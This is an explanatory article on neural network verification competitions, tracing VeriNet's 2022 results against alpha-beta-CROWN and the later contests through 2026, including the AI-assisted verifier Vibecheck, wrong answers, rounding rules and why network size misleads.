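VeriNet solved the same number of instances as alpha-beta-CROWN on four benchmarks, all of which vary at most 16 inputs. It solved fewer on every benchmark where hundreds or thousands of inputs always vary. This is surprising because Henriksen and Lomuscio had designed VeriNet for networks with many inputs.

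VeriNet can do well on a large network when the verifier has few inputs to consider. The cifar-biasfield benchmark, which the VeriNet team proposed, uses a photograph classifier with about 45,000 neurons. Its properties concern a bias field, a smooth change in brightness across the image. An extra layer at the front of the network produces the altered photograph from 16 numbers, which are the verifier's only inputs. VeriNet solved 70 instances, almost twice as many as MN-BaB.

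VeriNet was also very good at finding counterexamples. It found 228, one more than either alpha-beta-CROWN or MN-BaB. Three of them were on the large residual networks for photographs, where alpha-beta-CROWN found none. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed that benchmark and left out every image on which its own 100-step attack succeeded. VeriNet's whole deficit to alpha-beta-CROWN was in proofs, where it had 526 to alpha-beta-CROWN's 723. No VeriNet answer was counted as wrong in either year.

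VeriNet came first on one benchmark in 2022, the unscored cifar2020, which contains three convolutional networks that classify photographs. It solved 126 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 129, but VeriNet was fastest, or tied for fastest, on 109 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN on 78. Speed bonuses added 226 points for VeriNet and 189 for alpha-beta-CROWN, which made the final totals 1,486 and 1,479. Without these bonuses, which the rules have not included since 2023, VeriNet would have come second, with 1,260 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,290.

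The cifar2020 result also shows that VeriNet can handle networks with thousands of inputs, though two of the three networks were trained with a method designed to make proofs easier. Brix and colleagues note that few of the benchmark's instances remained unsolved, so it no longer separated the best tools well.

### Why VeriNet fell further behind

Speed bonuses account for only a little of the fall. Averaged over the 13 benchmarks in the table, VeriNet solved 74% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN, down from 91% in 2021.

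New and more complicated networks account for much more of VeriNet's deficit. Without the carvana-unet, vggnet16 and nn4sys benchmarks, VeriNet would have had 84% of the winner's total. On nn4sys it had 95 fewer proofs than alpha-beta-CROWN, almost half of its total deficit. VeriNet scored 81.9 on the 2021 version of nn4sys, which contained only networks for looking up database entries. The 2022 version added networks with a more complex structure, which estimate how many entries a query will return.

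VeriNet could analyse the carvana-unet networks, but only slowly. The three proofs it completed took 257 to 272 seconds, close to the 300-second limit, while MN-BaB took 28 to 41 seconds on the same three. These networks have around 300,000 neurons, and computing the first set of bounds may have taken most of VeriNet's time, although the published times are not enough to confirm this.

On the residual networks, however, VeriNet was sometimes faster than MN-BaB, taking 12.8 seconds on the first instance to MN-BaB's 30.4. MN-BaB still completed more proofs, 60 to VeriNet's 48, so speed probably does not fully explain the difference. VeriNet's bounds may have been too loose for the harder instances, which would force it to split them into too many cases.

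The best evidence that bounds mattered comes from oval21, which used the same networks and the same recipe for choosing instances in 2021 and 2022. VeriNet solved 13 instances to alpha-beta-CROWN's 14 in 2021, and 18 to its 26 in 2022. Between the two contests, the alpha-beta-CROWN team added cutting planes. Their tool needed the commercial solver CPLEX for oval21 and for no other benchmark, presumably to generate those cuts. MN-BaB, whose constraints on several neurons serve a similar purpose, solved 20 in 2022. The VeriNet team's description of its tool mentions neither technique. Oval21 is small and its instances change each year, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. On mnistfc, which also kept its networks and recipe, VeriNet solved about 85% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN in both years.

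A lack of hardware can't explain the fall. VeriNet moved from 48 virtual processors and no GPU to 32 virtual processors and a GPU, while MN-BaB came second with a GPU and only 8 virtual processors. VeriNet may have used its GPU less effectively than its rivals, but the reports contain no measurements of this. The GPU probably helped on cifar2020, where VeriNet had been fastest on only 5 instances in 2021. Part of VeriNet's gain there, though, came from the absence of OVAL, which had been fastest on 174.

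Tuning could have affected the results. The MN-BaB team chose its tool's settings by hand for each benchmark or type of network. The alpha-beta-CROWN team listed eight developers and four advisers, while VeriNet's entry listed only Henriksen and Lomuscio. A larger team can adapt its tool to more benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much this affected the scores.

The benchmarks proposed by the winning team, alpha-beta-CROWN, account for little of VeriNet's deficit. That team proposed the large residual networks and, with collaborators, nn4sys, and it won both, but leaving them out raises VeriNet's share of the winner's total only from 70% to 73%. VeriNet's worst result came on carvana-unet, which a car manufacturer had proposed. On its own team's two benchmarks, VeriNet scored 84.8 and 98.0, above its average of 69.

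It is harder to tell how much VeriNet itself improved, because the version that came third in 2022 is not public. The repository linked in the 2022 report holds an older version, which can't be used to reproduce those results.

Debona allows a partial comparison between the old and new VeriNet, because Christopher Brix and Thomas Noll at RWTH Aachen University built it on the 2020 version, adding separate upper and lower bounds for each neuron. In 2021 both tools ran without a GPU. VeriNet solved 185 ACAS Xu instances and Debona 126, but on mnistfc they solved 60 and 59. A wider gap might have been expected on mnistfc, since DEEPSPLIT had been 90 times faster than the old VeriNet in its developers' tests on such networks. Debona's own improvements may have matched much of that gain, or the extra speed may have brought few more instances within the time limit.

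In 2022 VeriNet solved 71 mnistfc instances and Debona 66, even though VeriNet now had a GPU and Debona did not. The gap was much wider on other benchmarks. Debona, which came eighth overall with 222.9 points, solved only two reach-prob-density instances, while VeriNet solved 36. Debona probably had trouble running those networks at all, so that gap is a poor measure of how far VeriNet's algorithm had advanced since 2020.

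## What later competitions show about complete verification

No Imperial tool has entered the competition since VeriNet came third in 2022. alpha-beta-CROWN has won every year since then, while the tools ranked below it have changed.

Brix and colleagues report that in 2023 alpha-beta-CROWN scored 930.9, Marabou 594.1 and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, 585.5. Marabou would have come fourth without the 100 points it received for the vision-transformer results, which turned out to rest on an unsound method. For 2024, Brix and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,200, ahead of PyRAT with 1,000.8 and Marabou with 751.0. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came last that year with zero, but the organisers had penalised some of its correct answers because of their format. In 2025 NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2, behind alpha-beta-CROWN with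 1,566.9 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,228.4, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues report these results for seven of them on the 24 benchmarks of the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Overall score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
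| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

### What remains of the Imperial group's work

The group's influence on the 2026 competition came through benchmarks, a training method and a former colleague.

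Two of the VeriNet team's benchmarks, mnistfc and cifar-biasfield, supply problems for a newer benchmark called relusplitter. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University created it by taking old problems and replacing stable neurons in the networks with unstable ones, so that each network computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose a neuron's input x always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply x. Two neurons that compute max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x) can replace it, because 2 plus the first minus the second is also x. Both new neurons are unstable, so a verifier may have to split them. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 relusplitter instances, and PyRAT solved 94.

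Another 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that Alessandro De Palma, Lomuscio and others published in 2024. The method trains a network on a weighted mix of two losses, one from an attack and one from a bound on the worst case. The resulting networks are still hard to verify, as the timeout figures below show.

Elena Botoeva, first author of the original Venus paper, now works at the University of Kent. In 2024 she was on the team behind NeVer2, which came sixth of eight. In 2026 she and Max Peeperkorn entered Bright, a verifier that makes it easy to try new splitting rules. Bright can hand some cases to a MILP solver, the kind Venus relied on, but its main bounds come from the same line of research as alpha-beta-CROWN.

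Bright did better than its seventh place suggests. It entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. On those 11, its scores total 1,000.5, slightly more than the total of about 995 for PyRAT, which came third overall.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines several established methods, including bound propagation with tuned slopes, MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

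VeriNet also had a team of two in 2022 and earned 70% of the winner's score. Vibecheck earned 97%. A small team can now build a competitive verifier much faster, and the amount of code to write is less of an obstacle.

But Vibecheck doesn't show that anyone with a coding tool could do the same. Bak wrote nnenum and has co-authored the competition's reports since 2021, so he knew which methods worked and what the benchmarks required. The main techniques were in published papers, the code of alpha-beta-CROWN was public, and most of the benchmarks dated from earlier years, so the developers had plenty to test against. David Shriver entered an early version of a tool called Agate on his own, and a last-minute bug made it produce invalid counterexamples. The organisers counted 955 wrong answers, and Agate scored zero.

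Vibecheck also came closer to matching alpha-beta-CROWN on familiar problems than on the hardest ones. Both tools solved every instance on ten of the 24 benchmarks. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and alpha-beta-CROWN found 36. That difference accounts for 38.9 points, more than half the gap between their overall scores.

### How many instances need a complete verifier

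alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances in 2026, or 94%. This makes the problem look nearly finished, but many of the instances are easy.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple partly to find out how many instances could be solved without complete verification. SuperSimple first runs a gradient-based attack. If that fails, it computes linear bounds, tunes their slopes, and stops if the bounds still don't prove the property. It never splits a problem into cases, so it is not a complete verifier, but it solved 1,551 instances, or 46%.

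Most of those were counterexamples. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack may therefore provide most of the benefit to someone who only wants to find faults in a network, but branch and bound matters much more for proofs.

The totals also depend heavily on one benchmark, SafeNLP, which contains 1,080 small and mostly easy problems. Without it, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and alpha-beta-CROWN 91%. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so a better tool could solve only one more.

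Other benchmarks are harder because their creators removed the easy cases. For two sets of large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team left out every image on which a basic bound could prove the classifier robust. SuperSimple proved nothing on either set. The 94% therefore applies to a particular mixture of easy and deliberately hard problems, and is no guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

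Of the 209 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN failed to solve, 190 came from five image-classifier benchmarks that allow every pixel to change. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances.

### How long the hard proofs take

Kaulen also measured what happens when a verifier gets much more time. He took six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

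| Images and ε | Network | Classified correctly | Also proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

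Only 5% of the checks (2,994 of 60,000) timed out, but they used almost 35 days of computing time.

In the first two rows, the standard network looks more robust than the wide one, at 66% against 60%. But if every timed-out image were robust, the figures would be about 73% for the standard network and 75% for the wide one. The timeouts therefore make it unclear which network is more robust. A researcher who picked the standard network based on the proved figures might only be picking the one that is easier to verify.

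These networks were also relatively easy to verify, because their training method rewards tight bounds. A network trained only for accuracy would probably be harder to verify at the same ε.

The competition can't allow 1,000 seconds for every instance. Its 2026 time limits add up to 147.5 hours per tool across both tracks, and SafeIntelligence and MathWorks helped pay for the computing. Kaulen therefore chose 60 of his 60,000 problems, including 18 that had timed out in his own runs, and the competition allowed an average of six minutes for each. alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs.

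### Wrong answers

Several tools that are sound in theory gave wrong answers in 2026. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them on the SafeNLP benchmark, and nnenum gave 58, 54 of them on SafeNLP. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's SafeNLP score from a possible 89 to zero. If the organisers had counted those 86 answers as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have passed PyRAT for third place by about one point.

These counts include different kinds of error. A tool may report that a false property holds, which is the most dangerous mistake for a user, or it may report a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's 955 wrong answers came at least partly from a fault in how it wrote its counterexamples.

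Two benchmarks test soundness directly. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encodes logic puzzles with known answers as neural networks. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on this benchmark. For SoundnessBench, the alpha-beta-CROWN team builds in counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of 2026 on SoundnessBench and lost first place there as a result.

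Rounding makes it harder to decide which answers are wrong. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one accepting only exact violations and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised NeuralSAT's wrong answers from 5 to 17 and NNV's from 0 to 19, because more counterexamples counted as valid and refuted more proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound". Its wrong answers rose from 55 to 437.

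Under the organisers' stricter rule for 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run that input through the network with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output clearly breaks the property, the tool that found the counterexample earns its points, and any tool that reported a proof receives the penalty. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

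As a result, two contradictory answers can both earn full points. This seems to have happened on a 2026 benchmark for adaptive cruise control, part of the extended track. alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 50 instances with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Each of those two tools must therefore have found a counterexample to at least one property that alpha-beta-CROWN had "proved", yet no tool was penalised. The rule is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but an engineer who needs certainty about a borderline case would have to check it further.

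The competition still does not check proofs independently. PyRAT's developers account for rounding, but they promise this only on a CPU, and in 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU. Ladner and colleagues say the long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that others can check. A user could then rely on a small checking program instead of trusting the whole verifier. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI model wrote most of its code.

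### Why network size is a poor measure of progress

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, up from 15 in 2022. This result does not establish that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general.

The properties were much narrower than that suggests. An image for this network consists of 150,528 numbers. In 2022 the easiest property let one of them vary and the hardest about 95,000, so none let the whole image vary. When only one number changes slightly, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout, which leaves the verifier few unstable neurons to split, even in a large network. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. It depends on which inputs may vary, by how much, and how the network was trained.

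Other benchmarks show the same pattern. The networks in a benchmark of image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, but it did much worse on two vision transformers that are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are hard to verify for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input and use smooth nonlinear functions. As with Sigmoid and Tanh networks, splitting can tighten the bounds but doesn't guarantee an answer.

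The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The alpha-beta-CROWN team simplified the transformers' design to make verification feasible, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image. With 100 seconds per instance, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties in 2026, up from 79 in 2023. Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT 70.

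ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. No tool has refuted them, but there is good reason to doubt them, because Marabou also reported proofs for all 200 in 2023 and its method turned out to be unsound. The competition has little chance of catching any wrong proofs from ACT, since the benchmark's creators had already removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs also lowered alpha-beta-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

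Verification of language systems is at an even earlier stage. SafeNLP tests properties of chatbots, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The verifiers analyse only the small network. They check whether it gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its rewordings. alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, and 662 of the properties were false. A proof does not cover rewordings that the language model places outside the box.

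Researchers are also working on larger models. For example, *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, is about computing bounds for large GPT models. But the competition has no benchmark of such models yet, and its transformer results cover only networks of up to three layers and the smallest possible change to each pixel.
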